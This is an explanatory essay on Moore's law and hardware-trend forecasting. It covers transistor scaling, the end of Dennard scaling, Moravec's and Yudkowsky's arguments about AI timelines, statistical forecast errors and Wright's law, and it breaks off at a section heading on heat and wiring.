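# Moore's law as a basis for forecasting, and how a predicted date changes if transistor scaling breaks down after 2017

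## What Moore's law says and what it measures

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, published the first version in 1965, and the trend continued for half a century, though not always at the same speed. Forecasters use it to predict when a future technology, commonly human-level artificial intelligence, will become possible. They estimate how much computing power the technology needs and extend the trend to the year when computers become that powerful. The predicted date depends on the trend continuing, and by 2017 the leading chipmaker had already fallen behind the old pace. How far the date should move depends first on which trend the forecaster extended, because "Moore's law" refers to several, and they have not slowed together.

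### Transistors and chips

A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. In the kind used in modern chips, the voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls whether current flows through the silicon between two other terminals. A few transistors wired together can compute a logical function such as AND or NOT, and a modern processor contains billions of them. An integrated circuit, or chip, holds the transistors and their wiring on a single piece of silicon.

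In *The End of Moore's Law*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks compares making chips to printing. Machines project patterns of light onto a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer, while gases react with its surface, adding material in some places and etching it away in others. Each wafer holds many copies of a circuit. Some copies are faulty, and the fraction that work is called the yield. Printing a circuit takes about the same time however many components it has, so manufacturers gain by fitting in more.

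Components can keep shrinking because a digital signal only has to mean yes or no. Brooks compares this to a pile of sand on a table. If all that matters is whether there is a pile, half the sand is enough, and then half of that. Halving a component's area requires lines about 0.71 times as wide. After 25 halvings, the lines are about 5,800 times narrower, and the same area holds about 33.5 million times as many components.

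### Moore's two forecasts

Moore's original argument, in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), was about cost. Adding components to a simple circuit makes each one cheaper, since they share one piece of silicon and one package. Past some point the cost per component rises again, because a bigger circuit is more likely to contain a defect and the yield drops. So at any time, some number of components per chip minimizes the cost of each. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965 and expected about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much. The number had been roughly doubling every year, and Moore saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, which implied 65,000 components per chip by 1975.

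Moore had little evidence. Brooks counts four real data points on the graph, with 8, 16, 32 and 64 components for the years 1962 to 1965, plus a single transistor treated as a chip for 1959. Doubling that one transistor every year for sixteen years gives the figure of 65,000. According to Ethan Mollick's historical study (2006), the 1965 point came from a product still in development at Fairchild Semiconductor, where Moore ran research.

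The forecast proved largely accurate, and ten years later Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, separated the growth into its causes to see whether it could last. Of the roughly 65,000-fold increase since 1959, larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for a factor of about 32. Together these account for a factor of about 640, leaving a factor of about 100 for what Moore called "circuit and device cleverness", which meant packing components closer together so that less silicon was wasted between them. Moore expected chip size and line width to keep improving as before, but thought cleverness could contribute only perhaps another factor of four. He therefore predicted that growth would slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade.

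Of the sixteen doublings, about 4.3 came from larger chips, 5 from finer lines and 6.7 from cleverness. Without the cleverness, there would have been 9.3 doublings in sixteen years, or one every 1.7 years, which is close to the revised figure.

Moore's 1975 forecast gave the correct doubling time but predicted too many components per chip. He had assumed that a new type of memory, the charge-coupled device, would provide the last gains from clever design. The device failed commercially because natural background radiation disrupted it, and Mollick recounts that growth slowed almost at once instead of over five years.

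Moore's graphs also included only chips near the limit of what manufacturers could make. The 1975 graph has no points between 1965 and 1968 because no product in that period came close to the limit. Mollick traces much of the law's reputation for unbroken accuracy to two 1977 articles in which Robert Noyce, who co-founded Intel with Moore, reprinted the graph without explaining this selection.

### Where "18 months" comes from

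The best-known version of the law has a doubling every 18 months, but Moore said "I never said 18 months" in Scientific American's interview *Gordon E. Moore*, recorded in 1997. Mollick asked authors who used the number where it came from, and none could trace it.

The 18-month figure has two plausible origins, and neither concerns the number of transistors on a processor. Michael Kanellos (2003), in *Moore's Law to rule for another decade*, reports Moore's explanation that the figure came from David House, an Intel executive. In the 1970s House reasoned that if transistor counts doubled every two years, computer performance would double every 18 months, because the transistors would also get faster. Kanellos put the actual pace at about 20 months. The economist Kenneth Flamm (2017), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, traces the figure to memory chips instead. From the mid-1970s, manufacturers brought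 out a new generation about every three years, each holding four times as many bits as the last, which is one doubling every 18 months.

A forecast depends a good deal on which doubling period it uses. In ten years, a quantity grows by a factor of 32 if it doubles every 24 months, about 100 if it doubles every 18 months, and 1,024 if it doubles every 12 months, as Moore originally projected.

### Six quantities under one name

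In 2015, Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said the company's chips had improved by a factor of 3,500 in performance and 90,000 in energy efficiency since its first ones (Fortune, 2015). Both figures are usually treated as measures of Moore's law, but the gain in efficiency is more than 25 times the gain in performance.

At least six quantities share the name. The number of transistors per chip is the one in the usual definition, to which Intel's *Press Kit* adds the condition "with minimal rise in cost". Transistor density is the number per square millimetre, and it grows more slowly than the count whenever chips also get bigger. Cost per transistor depends on density and on the price of processing silicon:

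cost per transistor = processing cost per unit of area × area per transistor

Clock speed is the number of steps a processor takes each second. Energy per operation determines how much computing a given supply of electricity can support. Most forecasters want computing per dollar, which is the amount of computation a dollar buys. They usually measure that computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers.

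Converting growth rates to doubling times makes the six easier to compare. A quantity that grows by a fraction g each year has a doubling time of d = ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. For costs and energy, which fall, the equivalent is a halving time.

| Quantity | Doubling or halving time | Period | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1 year | 1959–1975 | Moore, most complex chips |
| | about 2 years | from the late 1970s | Mollick |
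| Transistor density | about 26 months | late 1970s to mid-1990s | Mollick, 43 memory chips |
| | 2.9 years | 2002–2012 | Intel's figures in Flamm |
| Cost per transistor | about 3 years | to the mid-1990s | Flamm, stylised trend |
| | about 4 years | 2002–2012 | Intel's figures in Flamm |
| Clock speed | 4 to 6 years from shrinking alone | to about 2004 | Dennard scaling, explained below |
| | no sustained growth | after 2004 | Flamm |
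| Energy per operation | 1.57 years | 1950s to 2000 | Koomey's law |
| | about 2.6 years | after 2000 | Koomey's later revision |
| Computing per dollar | about 1 year | late 1990s to about 2005 | US processor price index in Flamm |
| | about 6 years | about 2005–2010 | same index |
| | over 20 years | early 2010s | same index |

Some of these entries are more reliable than others. Mollick gives the growth of memory density as 31 percent a year, which matches a doubling time of 26 months only if the growth compounds continuously; with annual compounding, doubling would take 31 months. The Intel figures come from a chart the company showed investors in 2015. Flamm finds it puzzling that area per transistor falls by exactly 38 percent at every step from 2002 to 2012, and suspects that Intel drew a trend line through its data. A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing, sold under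 a name such as "22 nm" that no longer describes a measured length. In the textbook account, each node halves the area of a transistor. If Intel's figures are roughly right, the company brought out a node every two years, but each reduced the area by only 38 percent, while processing cost per unit of area rose by about 7 percent a year. At those rates, the cost of a transistor halved in about four years instead of two.

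Koomey's law is named after Jonathan Koomey, who found in 2010 that the number of computations per joule had doubled about every 1.57 years since the 1950s. Some computers from that period used vacuum tubes, so the trend began before the chip was invented. Koomey and Samuel Naffziger re-examined the data in 2016 and found that the doubling time had lengthened to about 2.6 years after 2000.

The entries for computing per dollar are the least reliable. They come from the US government's price index for microprocessors, which is meant to track the price of a chip of constant quality, so it is only a proxy for computing per dollar. The statisticians never published their exact method, and they stopped publishing the index in April 2015. Flamm also reviews evidence that Intel's prices behaved differently from those of other chips. Still, the decline in memory prices slowed too. Memory prices fell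 by more than 40 percent a year in the late 1970s and early 1980s, but between 2011 and 2016 the various indexes ranged from a fall of 14 percent a year to a slight rise.

### Dennard scaling and its end

For about thirty years, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power, which is why so many people came to treat the six quantities as one. Moore noted in 1965 that a shrunken circuit could run faster for the same power per unit area, and in 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained how this worked. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that the law could not have lasted for decades without this effect, because a chip with ever more transistors would eventually have melted.

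Suppose an engineer shrinks every length in a transistor by a factor k, where k is about 1.4 for one process node.

1. The area of the transistor falls by k², so twice as many fit in the same space.
2. The engineer lowers the supply voltage V by k as well, which keeps the electric field inside the transistor constant.
3. The capacitance C, which sets how much charge the transistor must move to switch, falls by k.
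4. The transistor switches k times faster, so the clock frequency f can rise by k.

A switching transistor uses power in proportion to C × V² × f. After the shrink this becomes (C/k) × (V/k)² × (kf), which is the old power divided by k². Each transistor uses half the power in half the area, so the power density (heat per square millimetre) does not change. The chip has twice as many transistors, and they run 40 percent faster.

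A clock speed that rises 40 percent per node roughly doubles in two nodes, which is why the table gives a doubling time of four to six years. Manufacturers sometimes departed from the recipe by keeping the voltage high, which made clock speeds rise faster than this and chips run hotter.

Step 2 failed. A transistor switches on when its gate reaches a threshold voltage, and a lower supply voltage needs a lower threshold. But a transistor that is off still leaks a little current, and this leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. The rate of growth depends on the thermal voltage of the electrons, which varies with the transistor's temperature but not with its size. Meanwhile, the insulating layer under the gate had become so thin that electrons could tunnel through it. Taur (2002) named these two effects as the fundamental limits on scaling and described a rapid rise in the power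 that chips consume while idle.

Supply voltages are stuck near one volt. If V stays fixed while everything else scales as before, a transistor's power is (C/k) × V² × (kf) = CV²f, so it does not change. Each node puts twice as many transistors in the same area, so the heat per square millimetre doubles with every node.

Chipmakers responded by no longer pursuing faster clock speeds. Flamm dates the stall to 2003–2004, when chips could no longer dissipate the heat without expensive cooling. Intel cancelled two processor designs in 2004 and for years afterwards shipped nothing above 4 GHz. IBM reached 5.5 GHz in 2012 with advanced cooling, but its next processors ran slower.

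Engineers had predicted this. The essay *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* points out that Dennard's 1974 paper mentions leakage as a limit, and that in a 1995 paper Davari, Dennard and Shahidi expected leakage and tunnelling to stay manageable until 2004. Their forecast of when the trouble would start was excellent, but it was much harder to know whether anyone would find a way around it. Dennard, Cai and Kumar later reworked the scaling rules for a constant supply voltage.

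Transistors kept shrinking, because leakage made small transistors hot but not harder to print. By Intel's figures, the area per transistor fell about fifteenfold between 2004 and 2014, while clock speeds barely changed. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put more processors, or cores, on the same chip. Extra cores help only if software can divide its work among them, and Amdahl's law limits the gain. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, no number of cores can make it more than ten times faster.

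Flamm found that performance growth slowed on standard tests of Intel desktop processors running one task at a time. On integer programs, performance grew by 58 percent a year from 1995 to 2000, doubling every 18 months, which matches House's estimate. Growth fell to about 33 percent a year up to 2004, and to 17 percent from 2005 to 2016, a doubling time of 4.4 years. Adding cores did not solve the heat problem, because at constant voltage and clock speed each node still raises the heat per unit area by a factor of k if every transistor is working. Researchers whom Flamm cites projected that by 2018 as much as half of a chip might have to stay switched off at any moment, a condition they called dark silicon.

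Two forecasters in 2003 would both have said they were using Moore's law even if they were extending different trends. A forecast that computers would keep doubling in speed every 18 months went wrong almost immediately, while one that extended transistor counts could have remained accurate for roughly ten more years.

### Why the trend held so long

Firms kept doubling transistor counts on schedule because falling behind was expensive, not because any physical principle required it. In the 1997 interview, Moore called the law "a self-fulfilling prophecy" because firms knew they had to stay on the curve to remain competitive, so they put in the effort.

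Mollick's history describes this pressure in the memory chip market around 1980. The first firms to sell a new generation of chips could cut their costs quickly through volume, while latecomers had to match falling prices with higher costs. American manufacturers tried several risky innovations at once for the 64-kilobit generation, and most were late. In earlier years the whole generation would have been delayed. This time Japanese firms had improved their existing designs instead. They reached the market almost two years earlier and captured it, and after that no company could assume its rivals would be late too.

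Companies had to coordinate as well as compete, because a new process node needs lenses, light sources, chemicals and design software from many suppliers, all ready at the same time. In the early 1990s Sematech, an American research consortium, sponsored a shared roadmap of what each supplier had to deliver and when. It grew into the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, which covered the industry worldwide. Computer makers planned around the same timetable. Brooks describes how the designer of a new machine could know two years ahead how much memory would fit on a chip, and choose the other parts to match.

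The roadmap offers the best evidence that planning affected the pace. New nodes arrived about every three years until the mid-1990s. The consortium set out to speed them up, and for over a decade they arrived every two years. Flamm writes that the coordination "apparently succeeded", but its effect is hard to separate from that of competition. Intel had fallen three years behind the memory makers by 1991 and was already adopting nodes every two years to catch up, which it did in 1997.

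Rock's law, named after the investor Arthur Rock, holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Actual costs seem to have risen more slowly. In 1997 Moore spoke of Intel plants costing over $2.5 billion, and a Samsung plant announced in 2015 was to cost about $14 billion. That is a doubling about every seven years, though two plants from different companies are weak evidence. Chipmakers could afford each new generation of chips only because sales kept growing. Cheaper chips created new uses for computers, and computers made it cheaper to design the next chips.

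Larger wafers also made chips cheaper, because a machine that processes more silicon at once spreads its cost over more chips. The last increase, to a diameter of 300 millimetres, came around 2002. The industry expected 450-millimetre wafers by about 2012 but never introduced them. Meanwhile, chips became more expensive to design. Flamm cites an estimate that the cost of an advanced design rose from under $30 million in 2004 to $270 million in 2014, which only products with very large sales could justify.

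The shared two-year timetable ended at about the same time, with Intel's 14 nm node in 2014. By November 2017, when Flamm was writing, Intel did not expect to sell processors from the next node before late 2018, about four years after the 14 nm node.

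## How an exponential trend is turned into a predicted date

A forecaster who has picked one of these quantities needs three numbers to get a date: how much of the quantity is available now, how much the future technology will need, and how fast the quantity doubles. The calculation is short. Most disagreement is about the inputs and whether reaching the required amount would actually produce the technology.

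### The date formula

Let C0 be the capacity available in year t0, for example the number of FLOP per second that $1,000 buys. If capacity doubles every d years, then in year t it is

C(t) = C0 × 2^((t − t0)/d)

The predicted date T is the year in which capacity reaches the requirement R. Setting C(T) equal to R and taking logarithms to base 2 gives

T = t0 + d × log2(R/C0)

The last term, log2(R/C0), is the number of doublings still needed. Suppose $1,000 bought 10^12 FLOP per second in 2005 and some technology needs 10^15. The gap is a factor of 1,000, or 9.97 doublings. At two years per doubling, this takes about 20 years, so the predicted date is 2025.

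If the true requirement is ten times higher than assumed, the forecast needs log2(10) = 3.32 more doublings, which makes the date 6.6 years later when d = 2. This shift is the same whether the target is ten or fifty years away. The effect of an error in d grows with the size of the gap, because the formula multiplies d by the number of doublings. If capacity in the example doubles every 2.5 years instead of every two, the date is five years later. If the gap were a factor of a million, the same error would make it ten years later.

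| Doubling time | Years to close a gap of 1,000 times | Years to close a gap of 1,000,000 times | Years added by a tenfold rise in R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10.0 | 19.9 | 3.3 |
| 1.5 years | 14.9 | 29.9 | 5.0 |
| 2 years | 19.9 | 39.9 | 6.6 |
| 3 years | 29.9 | 59.8 | 10.0 |
| 6 years | 59.8 | 119.6 | 19.9 |

With 20 doublings to go, misjudging d by a sixth does as much damage as misjudging R by a factor of ten.

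The method is appealing largely because, when d is short, a forecaster can be wrong about R by a factor of ten and still get the date right to within a few years. This matters because nobody knows what a technology that doesn't exist yet will need. When the trend slows, the same error moves the date much further. At the six-year doubling time that the US price index implied for computing per dollar in the late 2000s, a tenfold error in R shifts the predicted date by two decades.

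### Four premises, and Moravec's forecast

The formula gives a year for any inputs. For that year to mean anything, four things have to be true:

1. The trend is in the quantity that matters for the technology.
2. The trend will persist, at the same doubling time, until the predicted date.
3. The forecaster knows the requirement.
4. Hardware is what holds the technology back, so the technology arrives soon after the hardware does.

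The roboticist Hans Moravec worked on a forecast of this kind from the 1970s onwards, and it is a good test because he explained every input. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) used the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, to estimate the computing power needed to match the brain. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so doing the retina's job would take 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 100 million MIPS.

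Moravec plotted how many MIPS $1,000 had bought since 1900. The number doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. Price mattered because humanlike machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than humans. Moravec concluded that suitable computers would be cheap in the 2020s.

The date the formula gives depends heavily on the doubling time. Moravec put the power available to a single robotics program in 1998 at 500 MIPS, which is 17.6 doublings short of 100 million MIPS. With doubling times of 12 months, 18 months and two years, all taken from the same graph, computers would reach 100 million MIPS in 2015, 2024 and 2033 respectively. These dates are rough, because the 1998 machines probably cost more than $1,000.

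A trend in computing per dollar predicts how much computing someone will have only if their spending stays fixed. Moravec's own paper describes a period when spending fell. Between 1960 and 1990, by its account, general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold while the power available to AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS. Computing got cheaper, but AI laboratories had less to spend on each machine, and they went from computers that cost as much as a modern supercomputer to desktop workstations. A forecaster in 1960 could have predicted computing per dollar perfectly and still been wrong by a factor of 100,000 about what AI researchers would have in 1990.

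Moravec expected the trend to persist, although he knew that engineers expected it to end. He replied that they had expected this before. In the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were about 3 micrometres across, they had warned about heat, stray radiation and the wavelength of light, but laboratories already had solutions and progress sped up. Moravec thought the new warnings of 1996 would also prove wrong, with existing methods lasting another decade and devices based on quantum interference then taking over. Transistors did shrink below 0.1 micrometres, as he expected. But two of the 1996 worries he listed, heat and electrons tunnelling out of transistors, contributed to the end of Dennard scaling about seven years later. The US price index suggests that computing per dollar stopped doubling every year by about 2005, and the interference devices did not take over.

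Moravec's estimate of the requirement, R, rose a hundredfold over 25 years. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls starting in the early 1970s with 10^12 operations per second, based on a count of switching events in the brain. In the mid-1980s, his first calculation from the retina, scaled up by the number of neurons, gave 10^13, which he expected a $10,000 computer to provide by about 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s, scaling by volume instead raised the estimate to 10^14, which he expected a $1,000 computer to provide by about 2030. Requiring ten times the computing power at a tenth of the price adds 6.6 doublings, or ten years at 18 months each. The date hardly moved because new data showed costs falling faster than before, which happened to offset the added doublings.

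In a published exchange about the 1998 paper, Anders Sandberg counted about 10^14 links between columns of neurons in the cortex, each carrying around 100 signals a second, and arrived at 10^10 MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec answered that counting signals is a poor measure of useful computation. Using Sandberg's figure instead of Moravec's makes the predicted date less than seven years later if computing power doubles every year, and about thirteen years later if it doubles every two years.

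Both estimates cover the computing power needed to run a mind, but not to produce one. Moravec expected large factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, to process training data and copy the results into individual machines. Getting that much power for the same money would take another ten doublings, which the forecast did not include.

The premise that hardware is the bottleneck got the most attention in the exchange. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, pointed out that the fields where progress had followed computer speed, such as chess and speech recognition, were ones that many AI researchers had avoided because they seemed limited by speed. Those researchers had chosen problems that seemed limited by how much a program knew, which faster machines might not help solve.

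The economist Robin Hanson also asked whose computer mattered. He argued that if progress depended on the power available to a typical researcher, funders should dismiss most researchers and give the rest supercomputers. Moravec responded with a small model in which 1,000 researchers start with 100 MIPS each, the requirement is 100 million MIPS, and the cost of computing halves every year, so the hardware is ready in year 20. With only ten researchers, each with a hundred times as much computing, it is ready in year 14. But Moravec did not think ten people could do enough trial and error in that time.

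This is a significant concession, because if the number of researchers can delay the date, the date depends on a second input that the formula doesn't contain. Hanson replied that the model needed a production function, a rule for how the rate of discovery depends on both researchers and machines. Without one, the best plan might be to stop all research until the hardware becomes cheap enough, then hire millions of people. Moravec still held that, under the conditions of the time, computer power was "the pacing factor for AI".

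### Yudkowsky's objection

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that forecasts like Moravec's cannot work even if the hardware trend is exactly right. The essay is a dialogue with several forecasters, whose lines are mostly invented. It uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI with abilities as broad as a human's.

The central claim is that R, the amount of computing an AGI needs, falls as its builders learn more. On this view, AGI arrives when the growing supply of computing meets that falling requirement. Forecasters can plot the supply, but they have no way to plot the requirement. The brain shows how much computing one design uses, and evolution arrived at that design by methods unlike an engineer's. Yudkowsky compares this with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict AGI for the year in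 which engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts.

Yudkowsky also disputes the idea that enough hardware leads to the technology. Until deep learning, which trains large neural networks with many layers, researchers had no standard way of using much more computing to get much better results. The essay's example is the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, where the winning entry in 2007 combined 107 separate models because training one much bigger model would not have helped. Someone who correctly forecast in 1988 what hardware would be available in 2007 would still not have known how to use it.

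In the dialogue, Moravec predicts AGI for about 2010, which several commenters thought was unfair. One quoted the apparent source, a passage in Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. It predicted that, if the trend continued, $10 million supercomputers would reach 10^13 operations per second before 2010, and $1,000 personal computers would do so by 2030. Another commenter found the phrase "Human equivalence in 40 years" in the book, which points to 2028. The 1998 paper also fits the later date, since it says that nobody would use a supercomputer to imitate one person.

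The supercomputer part of the 1988 forecast came true early. Moravec describes a cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers at Virginia Tech that cost about $6 million and exceeded 10^13 operations per second in 2004. Yudkowsky also counts this part as a success, but dates it to 2008, which is hard to reconcile with the cluster. Human-level AI did not arrive in either year. This is evidence against predicting that it will arrive as soon as the first sufficiently powerful machine exists, but weaker evidence against Moravec, who had said that research would have to wait for cheap machines.

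Carl Shulman made the best case for basing AI forecasts on hardware, in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. He argued that progress in AI comes from computing power, human research effort and time. Computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few, so computing power probably explained more of the progress and deserved more of a forecaster's attention. Many software advances also depended on better hardware, because more computing power lets researchers run more experiments and use methods that are impractical on small machines.

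Vanessa Kosoy objected that a slowly growing workforce does not mean slowly improving algorithms, because even a constant number of researchers will keep adding to the stock of knowledge. Mark Xu tried to reconcile the two views by suggesting that each algorithm has a range in which extra computing makes it better, and that returns fall steeply beyond it. On this view, new algorithms mostly extend the range, which would let performance keep rising smoothly with computing even though the methods change. Kosoy wondered why the relationship should stay the same across completely different methods, and nobody in the exchange had a firm answer.

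Chess is one of the few areas where the contributions of hardware and software can be separated, since old programs still run on new machines. One commenter compared the winner of the 1995 computer chess championship with a much later program and concluded that a competitor with the later software could have won in 1995 using about a fiftieth of the computing. Later hardware would have given an advantage of a factor of far more than 1,000, so by this measure hardware contributed more. The commenter added that the result reverses if the target is the chess of 2015, because the old program could not reach that level with any realistic amount of computing.

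A forecast of human-level AI is more like the second comparison, since no existing program can do what it predicts. Shulman may well be right that hardware drove most past progress, which would make the trend worth following, but we still wouldn't know the value of R. Later forecasters, including those who used several biological estimates of the requirement at once, responded by assuming that R falls as algorithms improve.

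### How forecast errors grow

Statistics can test whether trends persist, though it can't determine what a mind requires. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) examined how wrong people would have been if they had forecast the costs of many technologies by extending past trends.

The usual method draws a straight line through the logarithm of cost and assumes that any departure from it is temporary. Farmer and Lafond instead used a random walk with drift. If y is the natural logarithm of cost, then

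y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

where μ is the average yearly change, or drift, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. After a bad year, the usual method expects cost to return to the old line. In a random walk the setback is permanent, and progress resumes from the new level. The forecast is today's value plus the estimated drift for each year ahead.

The error has two sources. Shocks accumulate over the τ years of the forecast, and the forecaster has only estimated the drift, from the last m yearly changes. If the shocks are independent, the variance of the error is

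K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from accumulated shocks and the second from error in the estimated drift. The second becomes larger once τ exceeds m, so when the forecast horizon is longer than the historical record, error in the trend is the larger source of uncertainty.

To test this, Farmer and Lafond took 66 technologies, mostly from a Santa Fe Institute database, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. The set ranges from transistors and DNA sequencing to chemicals and beer. For each technology, they started from a past date, estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes, and forecast the cost in every later year for which they had data. This produced 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

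The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Good and bad years tended to come in runs. Allowing for this correlation gave a close fit, though Farmer and Lafond chose its strength to match the errors. Longer records gave better forecasts, at least up to 16 years, the longest they tested in detail. At horizons beyond about 11 years, progress was slightly slower than forecast, but few technologies had enough data to test this.

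Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. The cost of a transistor fell by an average of 0.50 a year in natural logarithms over 38 years, halving every 1.4 years, with a K of 0.24. Flamm's figures for manufacturing cost give a much slower halving time of three to four years, so this example is a better guide to the size of forecast errors than to the rate of decline. With the whole record and the fitted correlation, the 95 percent range is a factor of about nine either way for a ten-year forecast and about 35 for a 20-year forecast. Because cost falls so quickly, these ranges amount to roughly 4.5 and 7 years either way in the predicted date.

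That range assumes the drift stays the same. If the halving time of 1.4 years tripled, cost after ten years would be about 28 times the forecast, well outside the range. Farmer and Lafond's data include several clear breaks in trend, but they concluded that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. This is reassuring about an average technology, but somebody forecasting transistors in 2017 had specific reasons to expect a break.

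### Extending the trend in production instead of time

Moore's law makes progress a function of the calendar. An older rule makes it a function of experience. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. If x is this cumulative production, Wright's law is

cost = B × x^(−w)

where B and w are constants. Under Wright's law, companies can speed progress up by making more, while Moore's law leaves them waiting for the years to pass.

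Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared the two rules and four others on 62 technologies with 10 to 39 years of data on both cost and production. They fitted each rule to the data before a past date and checked its forecasts against the data after it. One rule, which combined time with production, fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it. For the other five, they measured 37,745 differences between the forecasts and the later data.

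Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The typical error was similar for all five rules, a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and just under 3 after twenty. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules.

The two laws performed alike because production usually grows exponentially too. Suppose cost falls as e^(−mt), where m is now the yearly rate of decline, while cumulative production grows as e^(gt). Sahal showed that eliminating time from the two expressions gives Wright's law with w = m/g. Nagy and colleagues found that the measured values of w clustered tightly around m/g. As long as production keeps growing at its old rate, the data cannot be used to tell which law is the real cause.

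Moore's law and Wright's law give different predictions when production growth changes. Suppose cost halves every two years while cumulative production doubles every year, so that w is 0.5 and each fourfold increase in cumulative production halves the cost. If production growth slows until the cumulative total doubles only every three years, Wright's law predicts that cost will halve every six years, while Moore's law still predicts every two. If yearly output stops growing, the cumulative total rises in a straight line and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Under Wright's law, cost would then keep falling, but no longer exponentially: the next halving would take about four years and the one after that about seventeen.

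This matters for chips because rising sales paid for each new generation. A forecaster who believes Wright's law would have to predict sales before cost. Nagy and colleagues could not say much about which law holds when production falls, because few technologies in their database had a significant drop in yearly output.

Later work has not clearly shown which law forecasts better. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) applied to Wright's law the kind of error analysis that Farmer and Lafond had applied to Moore's. In the great majority of cases, both laws missed in the same direction and by a similar amount, so agreement between them is little evidence that a forecast is right. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation, describes a 2021 comparison of forecasts for six energy technologies. Expert panels and models based on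 the two laws all tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall, whereas Farmer and Lafond had found a slight bias in the opposite direction at long horizons.

The same review reports a test in which Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to the transistor counts of processors from 1970 to 2014, then forecast the counts up to 2018. Every later chip in the sample had a count within the predicted range. But four years is only two doublings, and a manufacturer can raise the count by making a bigger chip, so the test could easily miss a slowdown in the growth of density or the fall in cost per transistor.

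## Why transistor scaling was expected to end, and when

The date formula also gives the year by which a trend has to stop, if R is set to the highest value the quantity can ever reach instead of a required value.

When scaling faces several limits, it ends when it reaches the first one, or sooner if companies stop paying to continue it. The first limit matters most to a forecaster, but its date is also the hardest to predict because engineers are always working to postpone it.

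### Leakage, variation and lithography

The leakage argument concerns the insulating layer under a transistor's gate. A smaller transistor needs a thinner layer, or the gate loses control of the current. By the 22 nm node, this layer was about half a nanometre thick, according to *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014). That is only a few atoms, thin enough for electrons to tunnel through, and this leakage helped to end Dennard scaling. Leakage increases the power a chip wastes while idle but does not limit its density.

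Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, cite estimates that the power wasted through leakage rose from 0.01 percent of switching power at the 1-micrometre node to about 10 percent at the 100-nanometre node. In its roadmap in the early 2000s, the industry predicted that leakage would become the main use of power by the end of the decade. This didn't happen, and a 2014 study put leakage below 2 percent of a processor's energy use.

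The argument was based on flat transistors, but in the 2010s manufacturers changed the shape. In a FinFET, the channel that carries the current is a raised fin with the gate wrapped around it. This gives the gate better control of the channel, so the insulator can be thicker. Using published leakage figures, Ho and colleagues calculate that 80 billion of the older transistors would leak about 520 watts, while the same number of FinFETs would leak about 0.01 watts. Under an ITRS (2015) timetable, the industry planned to start replacing FinFETs in about 2018 with transistors that have the gate on every side of the channel, and to start putting several layers of transistors on one chip in 2024.

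Very small transistors also differ from one another. When a part is a few atoms thick, one missing atom changes how it behaves, and so does the random placement of the impurities that make silicon conduct. Designers have to set the supply voltage high enough for the worst transistors to work, so variation limits energy efficiency and yield before it limits density. FinFETs reduced this variation too.

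Atoms eventually limit density, but estimates of how much room is left differ enormously. At the "3 nm" node, the gate pitch, which is the distance between neighbouring gates, is about 48 nm. The industry's 2022 roadmap projected that it would fall only to 38 nm by 2037. Ho and colleagues used 38 nm as the cautious end of their range and 2.5 nm, based on estimates of the smallest gate that could work, as the optimistic end. If transistors shrank equally in both directions, density could increase by a factor of 1.6 in the cautious case (less than one doubling) and about 370 in the optimistic case (between eight and nine doublings).

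Manufacturers have made features smaller than the lithography limit, which looked firmer because it comes from optics. A lens can't focus light to a spot much smaller than λ/(2 × NA), where λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how widely the lens gathers light. With a 193 nm laser and an NA of 1.4, the smallest spot is about 69 nm across. Markov describes manufacturers using this laser for every node from 45 nm down to 14 nm. The gates are larger than the node names suggest, but SemiWiki puts those in "14 nm" and "16 nm" phone chips at about 34 nm, half the width of the smallest spot.

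Chipmakers printed denser patterns by using software to distort the mask so that the blurred image came out right, and by splitting a pattern across several exposures. Each additional exposure costs money, so cost began to limit density. Extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, allows finer patterns in fewer exposures, but it requires mirrors instead of lenses, and in 2014 its light sources were still too weak.

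### Heat and wiring

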